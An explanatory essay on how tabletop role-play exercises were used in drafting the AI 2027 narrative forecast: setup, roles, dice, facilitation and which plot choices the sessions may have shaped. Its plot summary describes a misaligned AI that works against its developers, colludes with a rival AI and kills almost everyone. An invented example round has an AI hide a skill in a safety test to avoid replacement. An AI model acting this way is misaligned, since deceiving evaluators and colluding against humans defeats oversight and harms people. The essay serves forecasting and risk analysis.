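# Tabletop exercises as a drafting tool for AI narrative forecasts

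## Narrative AI forecasts and how role-play entered them

A narrative forecast presents its predictions as a dated story. A conventional forecast might give the chance that some milestone arrives before 2030. A narrative forecast might describe a company finishing training a system one month, a rival government stealing it the next, and a committee later having to decide whether to switch it off. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit forecasting group, published a detailed example about artificial intelligence (AI), *AI 2027*, in April 2025.

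The authors chose a story because they find most claims about the future too vague to check. Dated, concrete events let readers see years later who was right, and writing out the whole picture made the authors notice questions they had not considered. They accept the drawback that a story shows only one of many futures.

They also ran tabletop exercises, in which people play companies, governments and AI systems and decide how to act as events unfold. They list the exercises among the things that informed the story.

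### Where trend lines stop

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement, and scores on standard tests. From 2027, the AI systems in the story do much of the research that produces their successors, so progress compounds. The AI Futures Project calls these dynamics "inherently much less predictable" and thinks progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

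A modeller can put numbers on a feedback loop, even if it is hard to forecast. The choices of governments and companies cannot be predicted from computing power alone, because each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. In August 2027 of the story, American officials are considering seizing computing power from smaller AI companies and physically attacking Chinese data centres. Chinese leaders are considering another theft and action against Taiwan. Both governments are also considering an arms control treaty. Beijing wants one because it fears losing the race, while Washington shows little interest because it expects to win.

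The number of possible stories also grows quickly. Five decisions in a row with three plausible options each give 243 different stories (3^5), and a writer has to choose one.

The AI Futures Project explains on its *About Us* page that the exercise starts in April 2027 of the story because that is the last period for which the story feels to the group anything like a robust prediction. After that, the group expects major governments to consider extreme moves.

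### How the authors drafted AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, wrote the content with fellow members Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They say they drew on trend extrapolation, wargames (their other name for the tabletop exercises), expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text in a livelier style.

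Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) forwards, repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the result and started again. On the website they describe doing this once, but in the PDF edition they write that they started over "many times", until they had a finished scenario that they thought was plausible. Whatever the experts and exercises contributed, the writers used their own sense of plausibility to decide when the story was done.

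AI 2027 reports that its writers were not aiming for any particular outcome when they wrote the first ending, "race", though readers cannot check this from the finished text. For the second, more hopeful ending, "slowdown", they took the same starting point and looked for what would most likely leave humans in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that this was harder because they were steering a difficult situation towards a good outcome. The race ending is therefore a guess at what comes next, while the slowdown ending is a guess at the likeliest route to a result chosen in advance. AI 2027 also warns that neither ending is a recommendation.

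It is uncertain how many sessions contributed to the forecast. The website's main page gives approximately 25 tabletop exercises, plus feedback from over 100 people. Elsewhere, the AI Futures Project credits "more than a dozen" exercises, involving hundreds of participants, and also reports having run over 30. The highest figure may include sessions held after the draft was complete, but the project does not explain the difference. It also does not say, in either account of the drafting, at what stage it held the sessions.

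### The plot in brief

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In February 2027, China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. In March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply.

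By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo.

A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal, and in 2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent models. The United States and China agree to a treaty in 2028, and a very small group of people controls the AIs.

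Two committee members could change the result by switching sides. The largest event in the story is therefore a decision by a handful of people under pressure. Role-play can present players with this kind of decision, which can't be extrapolated from a trend line.

Other plot turns rest on premises that the AI Futures Project has since varied. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain no longer dominates, and two American competitors are only one month behind it. The change was made because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead by the start of 2026.

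### What a tabletop exercise is for

A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which participants take roles and decide how to act as a scenario unfolds. Typically, a facilitator describes the situation, players say what their characters do, the facilitator decides what happens as a result, and the group moves on to the next period. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) trace the military version, wargames, to Prussia in the late 18th century and note that people now also use role-play in business, medicine, politics and education.

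Organisers run these exercises for different purposes, and the purpose decides what counts as a good session:

- **Training people.** An official who has never thought about the theft of an AI model spends an afternoon having to respond to one. If the official leaves better prepared, the session has worked, even if the plot was far-fetched.

- **Exploring possibilities.** Here the organisers want variety and surprise. One strange session that exposes a risk nobody had listed may be worth more to them than five predictable ones.

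- **Testing a draft.** A writer places players at a point in an unfinished story and watches whether they do what the text has their characters do. If one player after another, acting as the President, refuses to let the company carry on, the writer has a reason to revisit that chapter.

Avin and colleagues say their game is for training and exploration. The AI Futures Project says its exercise has helped inform its thinking about how AGI might go, and that many participants have also found it helpful. Participants have included researchers at AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. The project does not describe the sessions as tests of a draft; that use is inferred from the fact that play starts inside the story.

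Testing also requires more of the organisers than the other purposes do, because players should not know what the writer has planned for the next chapter and the facilitator should not nudge them towards it. The second condition is hard to meet when one organisation both writes the story and runs the sessions, since a facilitator from the project is likely to know how the draft continues.

### From a free-form game to the AI 2027 team

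Avin and colleagues wrote in their paper, presented in February 2020, that nobody had yet used role-play to study AI futures. They had spent two years developing their game, so the first sessions date from about 2018, and had run more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants.

The early games were free-form. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years, with time to negotiate and make both secret and public moves. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator, so the results depended heavily on one person's view of the world. The organisers tried to correct for this by keeping up with AI research and by asking players afterwards which rulings they disputed. They later built a more structured version with eight fixed roles, divided among the American and Chinese governments,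 Alphabet and Tencent. Its players advanced along a predefined technology tree, and dice rolls determined whether their research succeeded.

Their case for the method begins with the kind of question it suits. Drawing on two earlier writers on forecasting and simulation, they recommend role-play where:

- the outcome depends on how several actors' decisions interact;
- nobody has a clear list of the options open to those actors;
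- many complex organisations may need to work together;
- the coming changes are large, so that past cases are a poor guide;
- the decision makers are in conflict.

The later months of AI 2027 meet all of these conditions. Avin and colleagues argue that so many interacting parties are too difficult for one expert to think through, and that conflict between players draws out ideas that a lone writer would miss. They also cite experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions more accurately than people who only tried to imagine the other side's position.

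Their argument about bias is less convincing. They hold that role-play can help people overcome psychological biases, and they support this partly with studies in which participants read the same data differently depending on the role they played. They conclude that larger and more varied groups are better. That may be right, but if a role changes how a player reads the evidence, some of what happens in a session results from how the roles were assigned.

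There is no documented link between this game and AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's About page credits no earlier game, and its list of people thanked does not include Avin, Gruetzemacher or Fox. The list names only reviewers who agreed to appear on it, so their absence does not rule out a link.

The team's earlier work was mainly written. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. In an introduction reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named Manuel, Kokotajlo recalls that he meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. He also worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, but the team does not say whether that involved role-play.

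AI 2027 describes Kokotajlo's 2021 story as a success because it anticipated AI systems that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. Apart from the export controls, these are technical and commercial trends. Anticipating them is some evidence that Kokotajlo extrapolates well, but little evidence that he, or anyone, can predict how two governments will react to each other in a crisis. AI 2027 attempted that harder kind of prediction, with a team and tabletop exercises.

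### Possible, plausible and probable

People often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" loosely when they discuss scenarios, and a tabletop session bears on each differently. An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if informed people can see how each step leads to the next, given what the actors want and can do. Calling it probable makes a claim about its chances against the alternatives, which needs a number or at least a ranking.

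AI 2027 makes claims of all these kinds. It calls its story one of many possible futures, and the team redrafted it until they found it plausible. It also presents the story as something like the team's mode, the single most likely case, with 2027 as the most likely year for AGI. The team's medians, the dates by which they thought an event was as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

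These statements are consistent. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode, but the event still has an 85% chance of falling in another year. The median is later than the mode because the event could happen decades after 2027 but not decades before it.

A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is probable. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11% (0.8 to the power of 10).

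A single session can show, in a limited sense, that an outcome is possible. If the players end up at war over Taiwan, at least one route to war exists under that facilitator's rulings.

A move in an exercise is more convincing when a player who knows the role makes it unprompted and other knowledgeable players see nothing odd in it. Avin and colleagues found that many of their players had some idea of what an American President cares about and can do, but that the same was not true of technology executives or the heads of AI laboratories. This is a particular problem for stories like AI 2027, where company leaders make many of the important choices.

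Probabilities are the hardest thing to get from a tabletop exercise. Running the exercise many times shows how often each outcome occurs, but only with those players, those facilitators and that starting situation. These frequencies are evidence about the real world only if the players decide roughly as the real officials and executives would.

The instructions to players can also pull a session away from the most likely path. As a rule of thumb, Avin and colleagues suggest that one action in ten should be something the player thinks is only 10% likely. In a game where eight players each take one action per turn for six turns, that comes to about five unlikely moves. AI 2027, by contrast, aimed for the most likely next step each time. If players under such a rule depart from a draft, the draft may still have described the most likely course of events.

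## How a session is set up and played

The AI Futures Project's exercise takes about four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Players act as the people and organisations with the most influence over AI, and one player acts as the AI itself.

The project describes its rules only briefly. Most other public details come from players and local hosts, including Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in a session run by a facilitator from the project.

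### The start state

Play begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story. A US company has just built a superhuman coder. China has stolen the AI's weights and can run its own version, and research is speeding up on both sides.

This does not quite match the story. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February, and OpenBrain does not have the superhuman coder, Agent-3, until March. Taken literally, the project's description of the exercise gives China the newer system and puts the two sides closer together, but the description is only a few sentences long and may have compressed the plot.

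As the previous section explained, the project regards April 2027 as the last point it can predict with any confidence. It gives three reasons:

- Major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer.
- No AGI company is likely to become secure enough in the near future to keep China out.
- The race to build AGI appears to be tightening.

These judgements may be right, but a session cannot test them, because it starts from the assumption that they are true. For the same reason, it cannot test anything else that happens in AI 2027 before April 2027, including the arrival of the superhuman coder.

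One of these earlier steps would have suited role-play well. In the story's mid-2026, Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once. Chinese leaders can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. The right choice depends on what each side expects of the other. Players who start in April 2027 never face this choice, and a player acting as President has no chance to force OpenBrain to protect its weights in time.

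Starting the scenario late lets players spend their four hours on the crisis instead of the two years before it, and lets organisers compare sessions that began from the same situation.

### Other start dates

At least one session before AI 2027 was published used a different date. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes playing Kokotajlo's exercise at The Curve, an AI conference, about four months before publication. That version concerned a takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability, in 2026. Mowshowitz does not say whether it also began with a superhuman coder and a theft.

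It is unclear how many of the sessions that informed AI 2027 used the same start state as the published exercise. If the authors changed the start state as they revised their draft, the early sessions tested a different story from the published one.

Local groups have since run their own versions. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, by the Munich organiser Parzival, advertised an adaptation that starts in May 2027. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028. At that point, a leading US company has an AI that works like a remote employee, codes as well as the company's best engineers, and matches human experts on a widening range of other tasks. The page credits the AI Futures Project with building the game but does not specify whether the project or the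 local hosts chose the new date.

| Version | Date in the game | AI at the start | Length of a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Curve, November 2024 | Takeoff in 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project's website | April 2027 | Superhuman coder | Not stated; Adler reports 30 minutes for a few months |
| Munich adaptation | May 2027 onwards | Superhuman coder, from the website's description | About 10 minutes for one month |
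| Montréal event | January 2028 | AI resembling a remote employee | About 30 minutes for one to three months |

### Roles and players

Adler's session had a dozen players around a conference table. Two of them were the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one person represented the whole AI safety community. Across the different accounts, organisers have also offered these roles:

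- the head of the leading AI company, sometimes with a separate player for its safety team;
- other AI companies and their leaders;
- China;
- Europe, or NATO and America's allies;
- the press and the public.

In some versions, players take the roles of real people and organisations. At The Curve, Mowshowitz represented OpenAI by playing its chief executive, Sam Altman. The American AI projects later merged, Altman lost a power struggle over the combined project in a dice roll, and Mowshowitz continued as Elon Musk. The roles offered by the Munich organiser included Xi Jinping, The New York Times and a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem".

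Choosing the roles for a session involves assuming which actors matter. In Mowshowitz's session, the player representing NATO and US allies kept joking about how irrelevant those countries had made themselves. The Endgame, a separate AI game for about 40 people designed by D. Scott Phoenix, originally included the European Union, but the EU players found little to do, according to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's essay about taking part in a test of the game. Europe may really have few options in such a crisis, or both designs may have given it too few, and it isn't possible to tell which from a session alone.

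Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part. On its funding page, the AI Futures Project (2025) writes that demand spread entirely by word of mouth and that it planned several sessions for senior officials in Washington in May 2025. Before then, few participants may have had government security experience. Mowshowitz heard in November 2024 that people with such experience had played only once, and that their session was "rather hopeful in key ways". This second-hand report matters for AI 2027 because national security officials make several of the largest decisions in it.

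### What players try to achieve

The project asks players to simulate their characters accurately. The Montréal hosts likewise tell players to act as their characters realistically would, given what those characters know and want, and describe the aim as building the most plausible future the group can. These instructions suit forecasting better than the rule of thumb in Avin and colleagues' game that players should include some unlikely actions.

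None of these descriptions mentions a written list of private goals for the human roles, so a player who takes China apparently has to decide what China wants. One player might assume that Beijing most fears losing the race, and another that it most fears losing control of the AI. They could make opposite moves from the same start state and both defend their choices as realistic.

The descriptions mention no winner either. A game made for a Contrary Research retreat does have one. It is also set in the world of AI 2027 but has no stated link to the AI Futures Project. Each team has four private measures scored from 0 to 100, and the team with the highest combined score wins.

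The essay on megagame design discusses the same choice, describing a simulation without victory conditions as more "scientific" but less satisfying to play. There is a strong case for leaving scores out when checking a forecast, because scored players will look for moves that raise their score, whether or not the real official would consider those moves.

### Setting the AI's goals

The organisers give the AI player a goal. At the start of Adler's session, he rolled dice to find out what the AI valued. The dice roll reflects the view, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first very powerful systems might share human values or be misaligned.

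Adler's roll produced an AI that would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. In a later session, the AI player drew from a set of goals that included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones.

The roll can strongly affect how the game ends. At The Curve it produced an AI that cared about something close to true morality, and the game ended well, although the players could still have caused a bad ending. Mowshowitz thinks a misaligned AI, which he considers much more likely in such a scenario, would have led to a bad ending, and he doubts the players could have prevented it.

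The odds behind the roll are not public. If the organisers used a six-sided die and assigned misaligned goals to four faces, about two thirds of sessions would start with a misaligned AI, however careful the players were. With only two such faces, the share would fall to a third.

The exercise can therefore show how people respond when they do not know an AI's goals. The organisers choose the probability of misalignment, so the exercise cannot show how likely misalignment is. AI 2027 supports its view of that likelihood with separate research on what goals future AIs might have.

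### Rounds and rising capability

A four-hour session has time for eight 30-minute rounds, or six if an introduction, a break and a closing discussion take an hour. If each round covers one to three months, six rounds cover 6 to 18 months.

The AI becomes more capable every round, at the pace forecast in AI 2027. In that scenario, AI surpasses the best human researchers in September 2027 and everyone at everything by the end of the year, about nine months after the start of play. With two-month rounds, the AI player would reach these milestones in the third and fifth rounds.

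At the slow end of the authors' range, those nine months would become almost four years. Governments could pass laws, hold elections and build data centres in that time, so players would face quite different choices.

It is less clear how far players can change the schedule. Players at The Curve agreed on a pause near the end, though Mowshowitz judged it too loose to work. Adler does not explain what would happen to the AI's capability if players stopped training or destroyed a data centre.

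Turn length also affects how often players can respond to events. The Munich adaptation gives players ten minutes for each month. Giving them 30 minutes for three months would keep the same pace, but they could respond only a third as often. Someone who learns of a cyberattack in June can respond in July in the Munich version, but may have to wait until September with three-month turns.

Sessions can run longer than four hours. A commenter on the megagame essay who had played in an AI Futures wargame remembered it lasting more than six.

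### Negotiation and rulings

Players spend much of a round talking to each other. In a session with 12 players, each would get two and a half minutes per round if they spoke in turn, so several conversations probably have to happen at once. Players' attention becomes scarce. At The Curve, for example, the OpenAI side tried to talk to the President about concerns over alignment (whether the AI's goals matched what its developers intended), but the person playing the President was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. Mowshowitz enjoyed this as a realistic touch.

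The facilitator, whom the Montréal hosts call "Reality", then decides what happens. The facilitator plays everyone who has no player, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

For any contested action, the facilitator has to decide whether the character could attempt it, how likely it is to succeed, and what else would follow. Dice help only with the second question, once the facilitator has chosen the odds.

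Rulings also have to be fast. The commenter who recalled the six-hour session wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, and felt that both the AI Futures wargame and The Endgame suffered from the game master's limited time for "quick ad-hoc calls". The megagame essay proposes giving each side stocks of capital, computing power and talent, so that players know in advance which actions they have the resources to take. The facilitator would then have fewer decisions to make during the session, although a designer would still have to choose the starting amounts and how much of each resource an action uses.

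### Ending and debrief

Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The state of the world by then can vary widely between sessions. The AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in every session, invasions of Taiwan in some and a world war in a few. In *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, a podcast episode with Kokotajlo, Boeree and Kurganov (2025) add that many sessions end with one person taking over the world.

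The public descriptions do not mention a formal debrief in which players explain their decisions after the game, but several players have written up their own sessions. Mowshowitz, for example, explains that he did not pay more attention to alignment because he did not think Altman would have.

A player's explanation helps a writer decide whether to put the same behaviour in a story. Without it, the record would show that the head of OpenAI neglected alignment, but not whether the player thought this was in character, misunderstood the danger or ran out of time. Only the first would be a reason to reuse the behaviour.

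### An invented round

The round below is invented. The AI Futures Project's public descriptions do not explain how players submit their moves, so the example has players write secret orders, an assumption based on the secret moves in Avin and colleagues' game.

**Example – Round two, June and July 2027**

The dice have given the AI player an AI that usually follows instructions but puts its own survival first.

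1. The facilitator announces that OpenBrain's AI now runs most of the company's experiments and that China is three months behind. *Assumption: the designers' schedule sets both the AI's progress and the size of the lead.*

2. Players hand in secret orders. The President orders a cyberattack on China's main AI data centre. China tries to recruit an OpenBrain engineer. OpenBrain's chief executive cuts a safety test from six weeks to two. The AI player decides that the AI will hide one of its skills during the test, to avoid being replaced. *Assumption: no player represents Congress, the courts or the company's board, so nobody at the table can block an order. The dice also gave the AI its reason to hide something.*

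3. Players negotiate for ten minutes. The safety community asks the President to stop the shortened test. The President is bargaining with China and says "later". *Assumption: two months of government business fits into ten minutes and passes through one person.*

4. The facilitator gives the cyberattack a 60% chance of success, so a roll of 1 to 6 on a ten-sided die will do. The die shows 7 and the attack fails. *Assumption: the facilitator chose the 60%.*

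5. The facilitator rules, without a roll, that China traces the attack to the United States and announces it publicly. The same ruling exposes the engineer, whom China's security services had approached that week, to an American search for spies. *Assumption: investigators on both sides work quickly and reach the right answer.*

6. The facilitator gives the two-week safety test a 20% chance of finding the hidden skill. The die shows 5, and the chief executive hears that the AI has passed. *Assumption: the facilitator knows roughly how well a short test works against an AI that is trying to deceive it.*

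7. The calendar moves to August and the AI becomes more capable. *Assumption: nothing that happened in June or July changes the pace.*

If the facilitator had put the cyberattack's chance of success at 80%, the same roll of 7 would have disabled the data centre. China might then have entered August six months behind instead of three, even if every player had made the same choices.

A writer who watched this round would have learned something from the President's decision to attack while still bargaining, because a player made it after weighing the situation, even though the facilitator had supplied that situation. An estimate and a die roll determined that the attack failed, so the result gives the writer no further reason to think that such an attack would fail.

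### How many sessions there have been

The AI Futures Project gives different counts of the exercises. It describes those that informed AI 2027 both as approximately 25 exercises and as more than a dozen with hundreds of people. It gives a count of over 30 when describing the exercise itself, and on its funding page it gives about 30 in one passage and about 35 in another.

These figures may refer to different things:

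- "More than a dozen" could be an early count that nobody updated, or could cover only the sessions that most affected the text. At 14 players a session, reaching even 200 different people takes 15 sessions, and more if anyone plays twice.
- "Approximately 25" could be the total when the authors finished writing. At 8 to 14 players each, 25 sessions would provide between 200 and 350 places, which fits "hundreds" comfortably.
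- The figures from 30 to 35 may include, besides later sessions, some that the project ran mainly to inform the participants. The two numbers on the funding page may simply date from different edits.

It is also unclear what counts as a session. Two groups played at The Curve, each with its own AI player and version of events, and the project could count that as one session or two. Any total may also include games that local groups ran without the project's staff.

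Only the figures "approximately 25" and "more than a dozen" apply directly to AI 2027, and neither shows how many sessions started from the published situation.

### Which rules are public, and versions without a facilitator

Anyone can learn the published start state, the recommended group size, the approximate length and examples of the roles. Local event pages add turn lengths and the facilitator's duties. These are enough to run something similar, as the Munich adaptation shows, but not to repeat one of the project's sessions exactly. The public material leaves out:

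- the possible goals for the AI and the odds of each;
- the AI's abilities in each round;
- any limits on what a character can do in a turn;
- guidance for facilitators on setting odds and consequences.

One commenter on *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame*, the project's public search for a developer, found "precious little mechanical information" about the exercise. Another, under the later megagame essay, guessed that the rules were ready for publication and asked Kokotajlo how similar they were to the megagame's design. The project invites people who want to run the exercise themselves to fill in a form, so it may give hosts more information than it publishes.

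An online version would need to make many of these rules explicit. On a page seeking a developer, the AI Futures Project proposed having large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play the other characters so that a session would not need a facilitator from the team. It hoped that millions of people would eventually play, and expected the online game to feel very different from the original while conveying similar content. On the project's funding page, its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also mentioned an online version for human players and a board game as possibilities. Neither page reports a finished version.

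In the game for the Contrary Research retreat, an AI updates every team's private scores after each round according to what all the teams did. Software like this can apply the same instructions to thousands of games, which no group of human facilitators could do. But if the instructions make cyberattacks too easy, every game will have the same mistake, and players who never see the instructions will have trouble spotting it.

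## What the sessions changed in the published scenarios

A session affects a forecast only if someone uses what happened in it to decide whether to change a passage. No earlier draft of AI 2027 and no session log is public, so readers cannot see whether and how a chapter changed after play. They can only compare the finished story with what authors and players have reported about the sessions.

Confidentiality may be one reason the record is thin. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher who has played the exercise twice, would not reveal his role or name the other players. His session followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

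### How play could change a draft

A session could affect a story in several ways. The examples here are invented:

- **Suggesting a move.** A player acting as the President hands rival companies' data centres to the leading company. Nobody on the writing team had considered this, and they add it.

- **Exposing a step that nobody takes.** In the draft, the head of the leading company volunteers to pause. Player after player in that role refuses, so the writers delete the pause or find a stronger reason for it.

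- **Changing the order or speed of a reaction.** The draft gives China three months to answer a cyberattack. Players answer in the next turn, and the writers bring the response forward.

- **Confirming a passage.** Players do roughly what the text describes, and the writers keep it.

Even if the exercises shaped AI 2027 heavily, most of their effects would be invisible to a reader. A move suggested in a session appears in the finished story as an event, but a reader can't tell that a session led to a step being deleted, a date being changed, or a passage being confirmed.

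A session that confirms a passage is also weak evidence that the passage is right, because players can infer much of what the writers think matters from the start state alone.

Lessons from the exercises could also reach the text through people who took part in them and gave feedback on the writing. According to the AI Futures Project, Jonas Vollmer helped run the exercises and gave feedback throughout the writing. Its list of reviewers includes Zvi Mowshowitz, who played at The Curve, and Steven Adler, who has played the AI. If a reviewer objected to a chapter because of something that happened in a session, the authors might well have recorded the objection as expert feedback.

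### What the authors credit to play

AI 2027 describes the effect of the exercises most specifically in a box at its October 2027 branch point. The AI Futures Project writes there that researching the scenario and running the exercises forced the team to be much more concrete than people usually are in such discussions, which gave the team a much better sense of the strategic landscape.

The authors describe an effect on their general understanding, but they do not name an event that they added, removed or moved because of a session. A session could easily have such an effect, because players have to make specific decisions. A writer can have Washington "respond firmly" to the theft of an AI, but a player acting as the President has to name a target, and the facilitator then has to decide whether the attack works and what China does next.

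In the nearly 190 numbered notes to the main text and the two endings, the AI Futures Project supports plot choices with published research, arithmetic and its own reasoning, and does not attribute them to sessions. A note on persuasion refers to someone else's role-play, the AI Box experiment, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.

When a reader asked why Agent-4 does so little to resist its shutdown, one author replied that no player in the sessions had tried the countermeasures the reader suggested. The author had already given other reasons for keeping the shutdown passage, so this reply does not show that the passage came from the sessions.

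### Three grades of evidence

The public record supports three grades of claim about a story choice:

- **Stated:** an author attributes the choice to something that happened in a session.

- **Matching:** the choice resembles something that authors or players report from sessions, but no author connects the two.

- **Possible:** a session could have influenced the choice, and the record goes no further.

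A story can match the sessions without having been influenced by them. Cyberattacks, for example, appear both in the story and in every session. The writers may have included them because players kept launching them. Players may have launched them because the organisers' start state already contained a major theft. Or writers and players may have independently reasoned that a cyberattack is cheaper and easier to deny than a missile.

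| Decision in AI 2027 | When it happens | Reported play | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft | February 2027 | Cyberattacks in every session, but the published start state is later | Possible |
| Continuing cyberwar between the two sides | From December 2027, slowdown ending | Cyberattacks in every session | Matching |
| Military moves around Taiwan | February 2027 | Invasions in some sessions, but the published start state is later | Possible |
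| China considers war and prepares to invade Taiwan | December 2027, slowdown ending | Invasions in some sessions | Matching |
| Committee to oversee OpenBrain | October 2027 | Governments sometimes leave power to the leading company | Possible |
| Merger of American AI projects under the Defense Production Act | By November 2027, slowdown ending | American AI projects merged at The Curve | Matching, for the merger only |
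| 6–4 vote on Agent-4 | October 2027 | No similar vote reported | Possible |
| US–China treaty | 2028, slowdown ending | A loose pause at The Curve | Possible |
| Bargain between American and Chinese AIs | Early 2028, race ending | No similar bargain reported before publication | Possible |

No decision earns the top grade. An author's remark in an interview or a research supplement could still raise any of them.

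### Retaliation for the theft

In the story, the President authorises cyberattacks in February 2027 to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then, China has moved 40% of its AI computing power into a single protected zone and cut the zone's external connections.

Players in the published exercise cannot make this decision, because they start two months later. They can retaliate for a theft, but by then the first American response in the story has already happened. Some early sessions may have begun at a different point, as the one at The Curve did, so they could still have influenced the story.

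The later cyberwar is a better match. In the slowdown ending, American attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25% by December 2027, partly because it has to test its data repeatedly for sabotage. By February 2028 the figure is 40%, so work that would have taken China ten months takes almost 17. The AI Futures Project refers readers to its security research for details of the December figure. Sessions may have persuaded the authors that both sides would keep attacking, but the percentages probably came from elsewhere.

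### Pressure on Taiwan

The story returns to Taiwan several times. In mid-2026, Chinese Communist Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion. In February 2027, both sides move military forces around the island after the theft and the American cyberattacks. In August, hawks in Beijing urge action because the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. In the slowdown ending, China is already preparing to invade by December and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown.

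The threat of invasion keeps coming back in the story, but no invasion follows. A writer who had watched players invade in some sessions and hold back in others might write this, but so might a writer who had never seen a session and knew only where the chips come from. The grade of "matching" therefore doesn't show whether the sessions influenced the story.

### Government control of OpenBrain

The US government tightens its control over OpenBrain in stages. In February, a staffer prepares options for the President that range from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers from the technology industry argue against nationalisation, so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract. By May, the contract requires everyone who works on the company's models to get a security clearance within two months. After the leak in October, the government sets up the Oversight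 Committee and considers replacing the chief executive, then backs down when employees protest.

In its summary of the sessions, the AI Futures Project reports that governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. The government in the story is slow, but it does act. The project may have chosen a level of government action between those of its most passive and most active sessions, but this is a guess, because it has not reported how often or how quickly governments took control.

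The employee protest probably did not come from a player's decision, because none of the public lists of roles includes OpenBrain's ordinary staff. If staff did protest in a session, the facilitator probably had to introduce the protest.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is an American law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defence. In the story, officials plan in August 2027 to use it to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

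In the slowdown ending, the government carries out the plan, and OpenBrain gains a five-to-one advantage over DeepCent. The AI Futures Project explains in its notes that this becomes politically possible because the leaders of the other companies do not sue and accept token payments for their computing power. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The project also explains that it uses the figure of 50%, although the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, because the other 20 percentage points are in small clusters, committed to critical uses or too hard to secure.

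The closest recorded match for this decision is in Mowshowitz's account of The Curve. The American AI projects merged in his session too, and it took place early enough for the authors to have changed their draft. In the story, however, the rival executives accept places in the new structure instead of fighting for control of it. A merger is also an obvious idea for anyone who notices how much computing power the smaller companies hold.

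### The vote at the branch point

The committee that votes on Agent-4 has ten members. A session of at most 14 players could hardly include all of them as well as China, the other companies, the press and the AI. The players acting as the President and the head of the company would more likely settle the question between them.

The count itself looks like a writer's device, since the same evidence produces a 6–4 majority for opposite sides in the two endings.

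The tabletop sessions may have contributed more to the arguments that the committee hears. Safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4 but have only circumstantial evidence. Other researchers and executives point out that DeepCent is two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. People given these roles might well improvise similar arguments, but no public account describes a session in which they did.

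### A treaty between the United States and China

Across the two endings, the human leaders pass up several chances for a deal:

- In August 2027, China approaches American diplomats and gets nowhere.

- In November of the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary has heard the case that China's AI is misaligned and is frightened by it. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. In the AI Futures Project's text, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

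- In December of the slowdown ending, diplomats consider doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging their research or creating an international regulator. They end up doing nothing. Both governments have worked on ways to enforce a deal, but neither wants to appear to give in or trusts that the technology would catch the other side cheating.

- In February 2028 of the same ending, OpenBrain's new AI, Safer-3, offers a compromise with China as one of three strategies. The President chooses to try to win outright.

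The treaty comes only after both sides have superhuman AIs to help them. According to the AI Futures Project's notes, the process for deciding who gets what is closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to a traditional negotiation.

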